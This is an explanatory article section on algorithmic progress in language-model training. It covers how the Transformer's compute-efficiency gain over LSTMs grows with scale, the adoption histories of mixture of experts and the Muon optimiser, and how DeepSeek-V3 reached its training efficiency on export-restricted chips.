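### Why the gain is a power of compute

Suppose that an old and a new method both follow a scaling law with the same floor E but different exponents:

L_old = E + a/C^p and L_new = E + b/C^q, with q greater than p

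If a developer trains a model by the new method with compute C, and the compute-efficiency gain is G, the old method needs G × C for the same loss, so

a/(G × C)^p = b/C^q

and therefore

G = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C is raised to the power of zero, so the gain is the same at every scale, as the usual calculation of effective compute assumes. If q is 42% larger than p, the gain grows as C^0.42, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6.

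The two measured gains give a rough estimate of this power. Epoch AI puts the first, 6.3, at 10^15 operations and the second, 26, at 3 × 10^16. Compute rose 30-fold between them while the gain rose 4.1-fold, so the exponent is ln 4.1 / ln 30, or about 0.42. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives 26 × (10^23 / (3 × 10^16))^0.42, or roughly 14,000. This is a rough calculation from two points, and Epoch AI's full fit rises more slowly. At 2 × 10^23 operations, its figures imply a gain of about 11,000 for a modern, well-balanced Transformer without mixture of experts, compared with 19,000 from the two-point estimate.

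The result is very sensitive to the exponent. In every row of the table except the first, the gain at 3 × 10^16 operations is fixed at 26 and only the slope changes. The first row uses the readings in Forethought's notes on the paper, which are gains of about 6 at 10^15 operations and 28 at 10^17.

| Exponent of the gain | Gain at 10^18 | Gain at 10^20 | Gain at 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 60 | 270 | 2,700 |
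| 0.35 | 90 | 440 | 5,000 |
| 0.42 | 110 | 780 | 14,000 |
| 0.48 | 140 | 1,300 | 35,000 |

Small errors in the experiments would be enough to move the estimate between these rows. If the gain at 10^15 had been 7.9 instead of 6.3, the exponent would be 0.35, and if it had been 5.1, the exponent would be 0.48. With the loss exponent of 0.094 that the team measured for the Transformer, raising the LSTM's loss exponent from 0.064 to 0.070 moves the estimate across the whole range, from 35,000 down to 5,000.

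A gain of 14,000 also makes the difference in quality seem larger than it is. With the middle exponent, an LSTM trained with 10^23 operations would end up about twice as far above the loss floor as a Transformer trained with the same amount. Returns to compute diminish so steeply that an LSTM would need 14,000 times the compute, or more than 10^27 operations, to match that Transformer. No developer would have attempted that in 2023. On the same two curves, a Transformer could match the LSTM trained with 10^23 operations using about 1/800 of the compute.

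The choice of reference method can determine whether there seems to be any progress. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget and never changes the method, the model's efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, assuming, as the paper does, that this gain doesn't depend on scale. A historical study that used old models as its baseline would therefore record steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had found anything new.

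### Weak points in the extrapolation

Epoch AI's essay on software progress accepts that scale dependence is probably important but objects to how far the MIT team extrapolated. The team had little compute and ran everything on eight older graphics chips. Its experiments covered 10^13 to 10^18 operations, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. The conclusions concern models at 10^22 and 10^23, at least five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data, and the slope could change over that range. Kaplan and colleagues' allocation rule also looked fine in small experiments but went wrong when developers extended it.

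The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and very few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. The team used a single-layer network with settings mostly from a 2017 paper. Removing one of the recommended settings, dropout, lowered a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and more tuning might narrow the gap further. The paper notes that people long thought stochastic gradient descent was far worse than Adam for Transformers, until someone found the right batch size.

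The set-up probably also favoured the LSTM because all the models read passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that LSTMs did as well as Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones, so longer passages might have widened the difference.

Other studies give some support to a steeper slope. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also had a larger scaling exponent than LSTMs on speech. For text, Sanderson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that switching to Transformers gave a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 operations, while the simple two-point line gives nearly 300 at that scale. The MIT team's own estimate for 2017 is 91, and Ho and colleagues' is 60. These estimates all exceed the sixfold gain at 10^15, so the gain very likely grows with scale, but they are well below the line's value at 10^19, which suggests that its figure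 of 14,000 at 10^23 is somewhat high.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the LSTM comparison at larger budgets. The nearest independent test, in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, starts from GPT-2, which is already a Transformer. The paper chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. It trained models on the combinations, with up to 10^19 operations each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute, and newer recipes were worth a factor of 3.7.

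The low figure for recipes agrees well with the MIT ablations, in which changes to the Transformer after 2017 mattered little. The high figure for data shows that the MIT total is incomplete, because it includes no gain from data. The product of the two factors again differs from the joint gain. The product is 44×, but the essay's joint gain of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years.

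For data, the gains may instead shrink with scale. Small models have little spare capacity, so careful filtering helps them a lot, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows and eventually disappears. If so, the factor of 12 would be smaller at the frontier. The essay's experimenters suspect the reverse for recipes, because many changes to the Transformer since 2019 exist to keep very large runs from breaking down. Small models train easily without those changes, so tests on them don't show the benefit. Neither study covers post-training. Its gains may also depend on scale, since Epoch AI points to 2025 work by Khatri and colleagues in which better algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by reward) changed the slope of the training curves.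 But Forethought knows of no work that gives a clean formula for the gain at each level of compute, like the one for pre-training.

### What a fixed budget would have gained

The two innovations differ in how much compute researchers needed to notice them. Extending the two-point line downwards suggests that the Transformer overtakes the LSTM at roughly 10^13 operations, which a 2017 graphics chip could perform in a few seconds. Anyone who tried the idea could have seen that it worked, even if nobody could have known how much it would help later. The Chinchilla correction gains almost nothing until compute budgets pass 10^20 operations, so researchers would have had little reason to look for it before then.

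Compute mattered much more for the size of the gains than for finding the Transformer. Forethought estimates that innovations from 2017 to 2025 raised efficiency 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but would have raised it 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a gain of only 20-fold at 10^18 operations in its discussion, but this is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold advantage the team measured at a smaller scale.

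Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. A small laboratory that already had Transformers in 2017 and never increased its budget would have gained very little from the other innovations in the study, while a company with the largest budgets would have gained far more from the same published ideas. The 2026 experiments show that better data could have helped the small laboratory considerably, but the laboratory would have had to find or buy it.

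## Mixture of experts and the Muon optimiser: slow and fast adoption by developers

The Transformer reached leading language models about a year after its publication, but some useful ideas take far longer. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network, dates from 1991 and became common in leading open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) only around 2024. Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters during training, went from a public speed contest to a trillion-parameter model in nine months. Both save training compute, and they differ mainly in how much developers had to build before using them.

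### Running part of a network at a time

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and usually holds most of the layer's parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of that one. A router, itself a small set of learned numbers, scores the experts for each token x, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

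y = Σ g_i(x) × E_i(x), over the k chosen experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it.

Training compute depends on the active parameters, the ones used for a given token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so the 6ND rule gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would have needed about thirty times as many.

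Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixture of experts in 1991 and tested it on distinguishing vowels. All their experts ran on every example, so the design divided up a task without saving computation. Sparse routing saves computation by leaving most experts unused for each input. In January 2017, a few months before the Transformer paper appeared, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the version that modern models are based on. They placed layers with up to thousands of experts between LSTM layers and built models with as many as 137 billion parameters.

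Google then moved the experts into Transformers. GShard, a translation model from June 2020, had 600 billion parameters, and the Switch Transformer of January 2021 had 1.6 trillion and a simpler router that picked one expert per token. Yet GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla were dense. Adoption by developers became visible with Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, in December 2023 and Google's Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. Press reports said GPT-4 already used experts in 2023, but OpenAI did not confirm them. DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss followed over the next year and a half. Recent models are sparser still. NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* lists Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Its name indicates that 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, or about 4%, are active.

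### What delayed the experts

Shazeer and colleagues gave several reasons why earlier attempts at sparse networks had achieved little. Chips were much faster at arithmetic than at switching between branches of a program, and experts on separate chips needed fast connections between them. Extra parameters also help most with a lot of data, and earlier researchers had mostly used fairly small image datasets.

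Routers also tend to favour a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early on learns faster, so the router sends it even more, and the others learn very little. Developers discourage this with a penalty, which in the Switch Transformer was

penalty = a × n × Σ f_i × P_i

where a is a small constant, n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to it. If eight experts share the work equally, the sum is 1/8 and the penalty is a. If one expert gets everything, the penalty is 8a. Each expert also has a fixed capacity, because chips run best on batches of predictable size. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a 25% margin, each expert can accept 160 tokens, and any excess skips the layer.

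In a large model the experts are on different chips, so each mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to their experts and send the results back, and then do the same again when training computes the model's updates. If chips sit idle during these transfers, reducing the number of operations may not shorten training. Engineers were still working on this problem in 2026. In describing its record times in an industry benchmark that includes DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-20b, NVIDIA mentions balancing the load so that the transfers happen while the chips are computing.

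Routing also makes training less stable, because a small rounding error can change which expert the router picks. Switch Transformers calculated the router's scores at higher precision than the rest of the network and began with smaller random weights, but one of its largest models was still sometimes unstable. ST-MoE, a 2022 follow-up at Google, added a penalty on large router scores.

A company serving the model has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token might use any of them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. A dense model with 32 billion parameters does about the same arithmetic per token and fits on one chip. A company with thousands of simultaneous users can keep all thirteen chips busy, but a small laboratory probably can't. Growing adoption by users may therefore have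 made the design more attractive to developers.

### How much compute the experts save

Estimates of the saving range from twofold to more than fortyfold, and researchers have disagreed about whether it grows or shrinks with scale. The Switch Transformer trained up to seven times as fast as a small dense model from Google, but a larger version was only four times as fast as the biggest dense model in the same series. In 2021, Artetxe and colleagues at Meta found a roughly fourfold saving at modest budgets, but it shrank in larger models. In 2022, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law to many such networks and predicted that even their best routing method would stop helping at around 900 billion parameters.

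Krajewski and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2024. They noted that the DeepMind team had trained every model on the same amount of text, which left the large ones short of data. When they increased the data with model size and used smaller, more numerous experts, they estimated a 20-fold saving in compute at 10^20 operations and more than 40-fold at 10^25. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the models they trained. A direct comparison by Ant Group's Ling team in 2025 found a smaller saving of about seven times. A model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense one with 6.1 billion after both had trained on a trillion tokens.

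*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes a constant factor of two for mixture of experts. That looks low for current models, and later evidence makes it doubtful that the factor is constant. However, so few leading models used mixture of experts by 2023 that a larger factor would not necessarily belong in the historical total for that year. All these comparisons also count only arithmetic and ignore memory use, although the sparse model can have many times as many parameters as the dense one.

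### What Muon changes

An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors from one training step into changes to the parameters. It starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change as each parameter changes. Most optimisers average recent gradients, so one odd batch of text has little effect. AdamW, the standard choice for nearly a decade, also divides each parameter's average by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. A parameter with small but steady gradients then moves about as far as one with large gradients.

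AdamW treats a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers, although they form a matrix that acts on all the layer's inputs together. Muon works on the matrix as a whole. Any update matrix M has a singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure the strength of the update along those directions. The update is often much stronger along a few directions than along the rest. Muon orthogonalises the update, which means it replaces M with something close to UVᵀ, keeping the directions but making all the strengths roughly equal to one.

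Finding U and V exactly would have made the optimiser too slow to be useful, according to Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's public code and record book. Muon instead shrinks the matrix until no singular value is above one, and then applies a formula five times that changes each singular value s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If two directions start with strengths of 0.9 and 0.05, an 18-fold difference, then after five rounds their strengths are about 0.68 and 0.76. Jordan's group found that the remaining unevenness hardly matters. The procedure needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips perform quickly.

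Muon updates only the weight matrices inside the network, and AdamW still updates the input and output layers. As *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains, Muon uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two, but it needs the full matrix for each update. The full-matrix requirement is awkward in large training runs, where developers split matrices across many chips.

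### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

In the nanoGPT speed contest, entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible. The starting point, a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes in May 2024. By early 2025 a run took three minutes and about 5 × 10^17 operations, less than a five-millionth of Kimi K2's training compute.

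Jordan had developed many of Muon's details in an earlier contest on image recognition. The main mathematical step came from Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who were studying a simplified form of Shampoo, a 2018 optimiser that also treats weights as matrices. Bernstein sent Jordan's group a draft, and the group tried variations on its method. In October 2024 Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Two weeks later, Jordan had spread its extra computation across the eight chips.

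| Date | Best time | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's baseline |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better learning rate and encoding of word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 min | Newer network components, Muon's work spread across chips, newer software |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 min | Faster attention software and longer passages |
| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 min | Many small changes |
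| About October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 86 s | 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | A small addition to attention |
| Later in 2026 | 79.7 s, or 77.5 s | Best human time, and a company's claim for its automated system |

The times up to January 2025 are from Jordan. The later ones are, in order, from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, METR (2026), djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) and BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. The times are not perfectly comparable because the organisers changed the timing rules in February 2025.

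METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026. It attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up to shallow or moderate ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library. Most of the early progress came from adopting published research. Muon was the only idea among the first 20 records that originated in the contest, and it cut the time by only about a fifth when it first appeared.

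Early results suggested that the gains would carry over to larger models. Jordan reports that the contest's October 2024 recipe, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the full-sized GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That saving came from the whole recipe, not Muon alone. In February 2025, Moonshot published a scaling study reporting that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot also used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

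Moonshot had added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step so that they don't keep growing over a long run, and had rescaled Muon's updates. If every singular value of an m × n matrix equals one, a typical entry has size 1/√max(m, n). This is 1/32 when the longer side is 1,024 and 1/64 when it is 4,096. Multiplying by 0.2√max(m, n), the factor that *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) takes from Moonshot's paper, makes a typical entry 0.2 in both cases. This is about the size of AdamW's updates, so developers could start from the learning rates they already used.

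Another problem appeared in larger trials. The scores that attention uses to compare queries with keys grew very large, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, checks the largest score after each step and shrinks the query and key weights if that score exceeds 100. If the score is 400, for example, halving both sets of weights brings it to 100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Kimi K2 completed training without a spike in loss, and lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models trained with Muon.

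| Stage | Mixture of experts | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Forerunner | 1991: small networks with a gate | 2018: Shampoo |
| Practical version | January 2017: sparse layers | October 2024: speed contest |
| Test at larger scale | June 2020: GShard | February 2025: Moonshot's scaling study |
| First model with a trillion parameters | January 2021: Switch Transformer | July 2025: Kimi K2 |
| First confirmed use in a leading model | December 2023 to February 2024: Mixtral, Gemini 1.5 | July 2025: Kimi K2 |
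| Wider use | 2024–2025: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4, gpt-oss | 2025–2026: GLM-4.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Practical version to leading model | About 7 years | 9 months |

The time to adoption depends on when one starts counting. Seven years passed between Shampoo and Kimi K2, and three and a half between GShard and Mixtral. Measured from its first practical version, Muon was still adopted much faster than mixture of experts, though less completely. The Muon adopters named here are all Chinese companies that publish their methods, while the leading American laboratories seldom say which optimiser they use.

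### Does the speed-up survive in larger models?

Kimi K2 shows that Muon works in a very large training run, but not how much compute it saved, because nobody also trained the model with AdamW. Estimates of the saving have to come from controlled comparisons of much smaller models.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately and trained on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. They measured each alternative's speed-up by fitting a curve to AdamW's results and calculating how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon's speed-up fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it brought no improvement on benchmarks,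 and the fitted curves projected that it would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion.

They think poor baselines explain much of why their results differ from earlier claims. Correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as many papers had claimed for a new optimiser.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, replied that the shrinking advantage may come from poor tuning. They found that Muon kept its speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay were scaled correctly with model size, but quickly lost it when they were not. Tuning matters so much because, with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds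 to a 40% difference in compute.

They also call Moonshot's rescaling incorrect. In their analysis, the right step size for a square matrix is the same at any width, but Moonshot's factor doubles the step size when the width quadruples, unless the developer lowers the learning rate to compensate. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the best settings from smaller models rather than using one fixed setting. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have been less well tuned at that size.

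A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), partly supports both sides. Ordinary Muon was again about 10% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A version that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed was 20–30% ahead, and its lead grew with longer training. That version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. Ordinary Muon's gain probably does shrink under common settings, but this doesn't seem to be inherent in orthogonalising updates. One study, *Muon* (2025), found that Muon needed only 48–52% of AdamW's compute, with a slightly larger saving in larger models.

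Saving data or operations doesn't always save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models in wall-clock time because the standard Muon code took more than half of the training time. Jordan had reported an overhead below 2% in the speed contest. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the same pattern in image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon reached a lower loss in a given number of steps, while AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. Good engineering can remove much of this overhead, but a developer who copies only the formula may gain nothing.

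The comparison between Muon and AdamW can also change after pre-training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW did better after fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) once the models had been pre-trained on enough text. Larger models needed less text per parameter to reach this point. The reversal could matter for frontier models, which train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

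Muon seems more likely to speed up training by 1.1 to 1.4 times, saving roughly 10–30% of the compute, than to halve the compute needed, at least at around a billion parameters. Mixture of experts probably saves much more, but developers adopted Muon more quickly. Muon was easy to try because it replaced one component of the training code and left the finished model's design unchanged. Mixture of experts affects how developers divide a model across chips, how they keep training stable and what serving the model costs.

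### Cheap tests and missing failures

A typical run in the speed contest now uses eight chips for about 80 seconds, so even ten repetitions take less than two chip-hours. Students and people running AI agents can afford that. The contest has a separate track for optimisers, on which human contributors reduced the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,600. For Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models made 153 autonomous attempts at this track. The best attempt reached 2,726 steps, or 82% of the reduction that humans achieved.

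A small experiment can show that mixture of experts lowers the loss for a given number of operations, but not whether the traffic between thousands of chips will cancel the gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study that compared algorithms on a 165-million-parameter model and left out a full mixture-of-experts design for lack of compute. Insight was probably the main limit on Muon before October 2024, since the experiments needed little compute and developers adopted it quickly. Engineering, along with the memory and network speed of the available chips, more likely limited mixture of experts after 2017.

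Both histories are about ideas that succeeded, so they make research look easier than it is. Wen and colleagues list ten optimisers, including Muon, whose inventors claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times. In 2025 they knew of only one notable case of large-scale adoption, Kimi K2. djumpling gives an unusually full account of failure in the speed contest. The team of three students tried a couple of dozen changes, about a third of which failed in their first run. The one that finally worked saved 0.6 seconds, or less than 1%. Finding it also took the compute used in the other attempts, which the record list leaves out.

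A short test can also reject good ideas. AdEMAMix, one of the students' failures, is an optimiser that keeps an average of past gradients reaching back tens of thousands of steps, but a contest run lasts fewer than 1,500. In a 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, AdEMAMix outperformed Muon, though Wen and colleagues suspect that small batches explain much of that result.

Studies of algorithmic progress can also have this bias because of how they choose cases. Josephson's team picked algorithms that appeared repeatedly across well-known model families, reasonably assuming that these were more likely to be real improvements. Such a sample can show how much successful ideas help, but not how many experiments it takes to find one. It also makes adoption look faster than it is, because it omits ideas that still need better hardware or engineering, as mixture of experts did in 2015.

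## DeepSeek-V3: what better algorithms achieved with restricted chips

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with several other features that save memory and time. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with US export controls. It does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek-V3 still scored close to leading American models on many benchmarks, which made it a standard example in arguments about whether better algorithms can substitute for compute.

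### Storing less for each token

When a Transformer writes text, it compares each new token with the earlier ones. Chips store the earlier tokens' keys and values in a "KV cache" to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head's key and value for a token contain 128 numbers each, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

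Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in its previous model, stores a compressed version. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the steps:

1. A learned matrix reduces the token's 7,168-number representation to 512 numbers.
2. Another matrix produces a 64-number key that carries the token's position and serves all the heads.
3. The chips store only these 576 numbers.
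4. When a later token needs them, further matrices expand the 512 numbers into a separate key and value for each head.

This makes the cache 57 times smaller. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 512. Those 512 gigabytes would fill more than six chips with 80 gigabytes each. Multi-query attention, a 2019 method in which all heads share one key and one value, would shrink the cache further. It would store only 256 numbers per layer here, though it slightly worsened predictions in its original tests.

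Latent attention mainly helps a company serve more users with the same chips. It does little to reduce training compute, so it can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 took so few chip-hours to train.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, a chip can in theory multiply matrices twice as fast, and the numbers take up half the memory. But an 8-bit format rounds coarsely and turns very small values into zero. DeepSeek limited the damage in four ways:

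1. It divided the numbers passing through the network into groups of 128, and the weights into blocks of 128 by 128. It scaled each group to fit the format, so that one unusually large value affects only its own group.
2. It did most matrix multiplications on the scaled 8-bit numbers.
3. After every 128 products, it moved the running total to 32-bit storage and undid the scaling. The H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits when they add, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products.
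4. It kept sensitive parts, including attention and the router, at higher precision, along with the master copy of the weights.

In trials on two smaller models, 8-bit training kept the loss within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that difference is equivalent to losing about 5% of the compute, which is small compared with the gain from arithmetic that is up to twice as fast. 8-bit training shortens a run but doesn't reduce training compute as usually measured, because the number of operations stays the same.

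Because of the slow connections, moving tokens between experts on different machines took about as long as the calculations. To reduce the delay, DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the transfers while the chips were calculating. The transfers occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800.

### Where the elevenfold gap comes from

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with comparable or worse performance. The table adds training compute estimated with C = 6ND, using active parameters for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's published figure of about 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama.

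| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.3 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.04 |

Fewer operations per token explain almost the whole gap. DeepSeek and Meta trained on similar amounts of text, and their chips each performed about the same number of operations per second. Meta trained in 16-bit, so DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling seem only to have offset the time lost to slow connections and to sending data between experts. The main saving in operations came from mixture of experts, which Google researchers had made practical in 2017.

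Llama 3.1 405B is also an easy model to beat on efficiency. In DeepSeek's tests of models before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, another dense model, outscored it on MMLU (85.0 to 84.4) and on competition mathematics problems (54.4 to 49.0) with less than a fifth of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 beat both models on both tests, scoring 87.1 and 61.6, while using about half as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5.

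Llama was slightly better at predicting general text, with 0.542 bits per byte against DeepSeek-V3's 0.548. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent holds here, DeepSeek would have needed about 25% more compute to close that gap, reducing its compute advantage to about ninefold. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data, so better-chosen data probably explains part of its lead on those subjects.

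### What the chip-hours leave out

DeepSeek-V3's training cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

The tests described in the same document give a rough minimum for the compute used in experiments. DeepSeek made eight comparison runs to check two techniques, one that trains the model to predict an extra token ahead and one that balances work between experts. By the 6ND rule, these runs took about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or 11% of the final run. Adding the 8-bit trials would bring the total to nearly a fifth of the final run if their 16-bit baselines were separate runs. This counts only the experiments DeepSeek chose to publish, most of which succeeded. The final run needed no restarts from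 an earlier point, but we can't tell from the reported hours how many earlier attempts failed. The hours also exclude the pay of the engineers who wrote custom low-level code for the H800.

Post-training appears to have taken only 5,000 chip-hours, partly because other models had generated some of the training data. An internal version of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, produced worked answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and DeepSeek-V2.5 drafted other examples. This is a form of distillation, and the 5,000 hours exclude the compute used to train those models. TechRadar's *Nvidia out?* reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on its models, but the article doesn't substantiate the accusation. The R1 data can't explain the scores from before post-training, although text written by other models could have entered the pre-training data.

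### Small experiments on compute and algorithms

Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as a case study to ask whether language models would keep improving if compute stopped growing. They call a method compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at low compute but is useful at larger scale. Compute-dependent methods are therefore the same as scale-dependent innovations.

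They call both the Transformer and mixture of experts compute-dependent, and estimate from published results that mixture of experts cuts training compute by a factor of 7 to 11. The compute-independent methods they reviewed each gave less than a twofold gain. However, the upper figure of 11 is the ratio of Llama's chip-hours to DeepSeek's, so it isn't independent evidence of what caused that ratio.

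They also trained small copies of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each and recorded how soon each variant reached the baseline's final loss. If a variant never reached that loss, they measured how soon the baseline reached the variant's best loss. Josephson's summary mentions one model with 165 million parameters, but the paper reports two smaller sizes.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
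|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers in a stable range) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (reduces slow memory transfers) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The results fit the two categories only loosely. The combined gain from the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither "dependent" method clearly beat the baseline. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time by a third, but this measure doesn't include that saving because the number of steps didn't fall. The published figures for sparse attention also conflict. In the larger model it reached a lower loss than the baseline, 3.418 against 3.542, which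 should give a gain above one by the paper's own definition. The experiments covered only two model sizes, both very small by current standards, so they can't establish how the gains would change at the frontier.

The paper concludes that chip controls may slow progress but can't stop it, and that developers with few chips can still find and use compute-independent improvements, while the largest gains require large-scale compute to test and refine. The claim about developers with few chips seems safe, but DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because DeepSeek wasn't short of compute by historical standards. Its final training run used more than five times as much compute as Chinchilla's.

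### How chip controls could still bind

A developer with enough chips for one efficient training run can still have too few to find new algorithmic ideas or serve its customers. Josephson argues that export controls slow progress mainly by making it harder to discover and test methods that depend on large amounts of compute. Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of rapid AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at full frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s.

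DeepSeek's tests support that reply. The larger tests used about 7 × 10^22 operations each, more than twenty times the largest fixed budget in the Chinchilla study. At the speed of the final run, one such test would occupy all 2,048 chips for a little over a day. With a tenth of the chips it would take about 12 days, and the company could try far fewer ideas in a year. It is not known how many chips DeepSeek has in total. TechRadar repeats a rumour that it used as many as 50,000 Nvidia chips for R1, which would make 2,048 a small fraction of its stock, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the figure.

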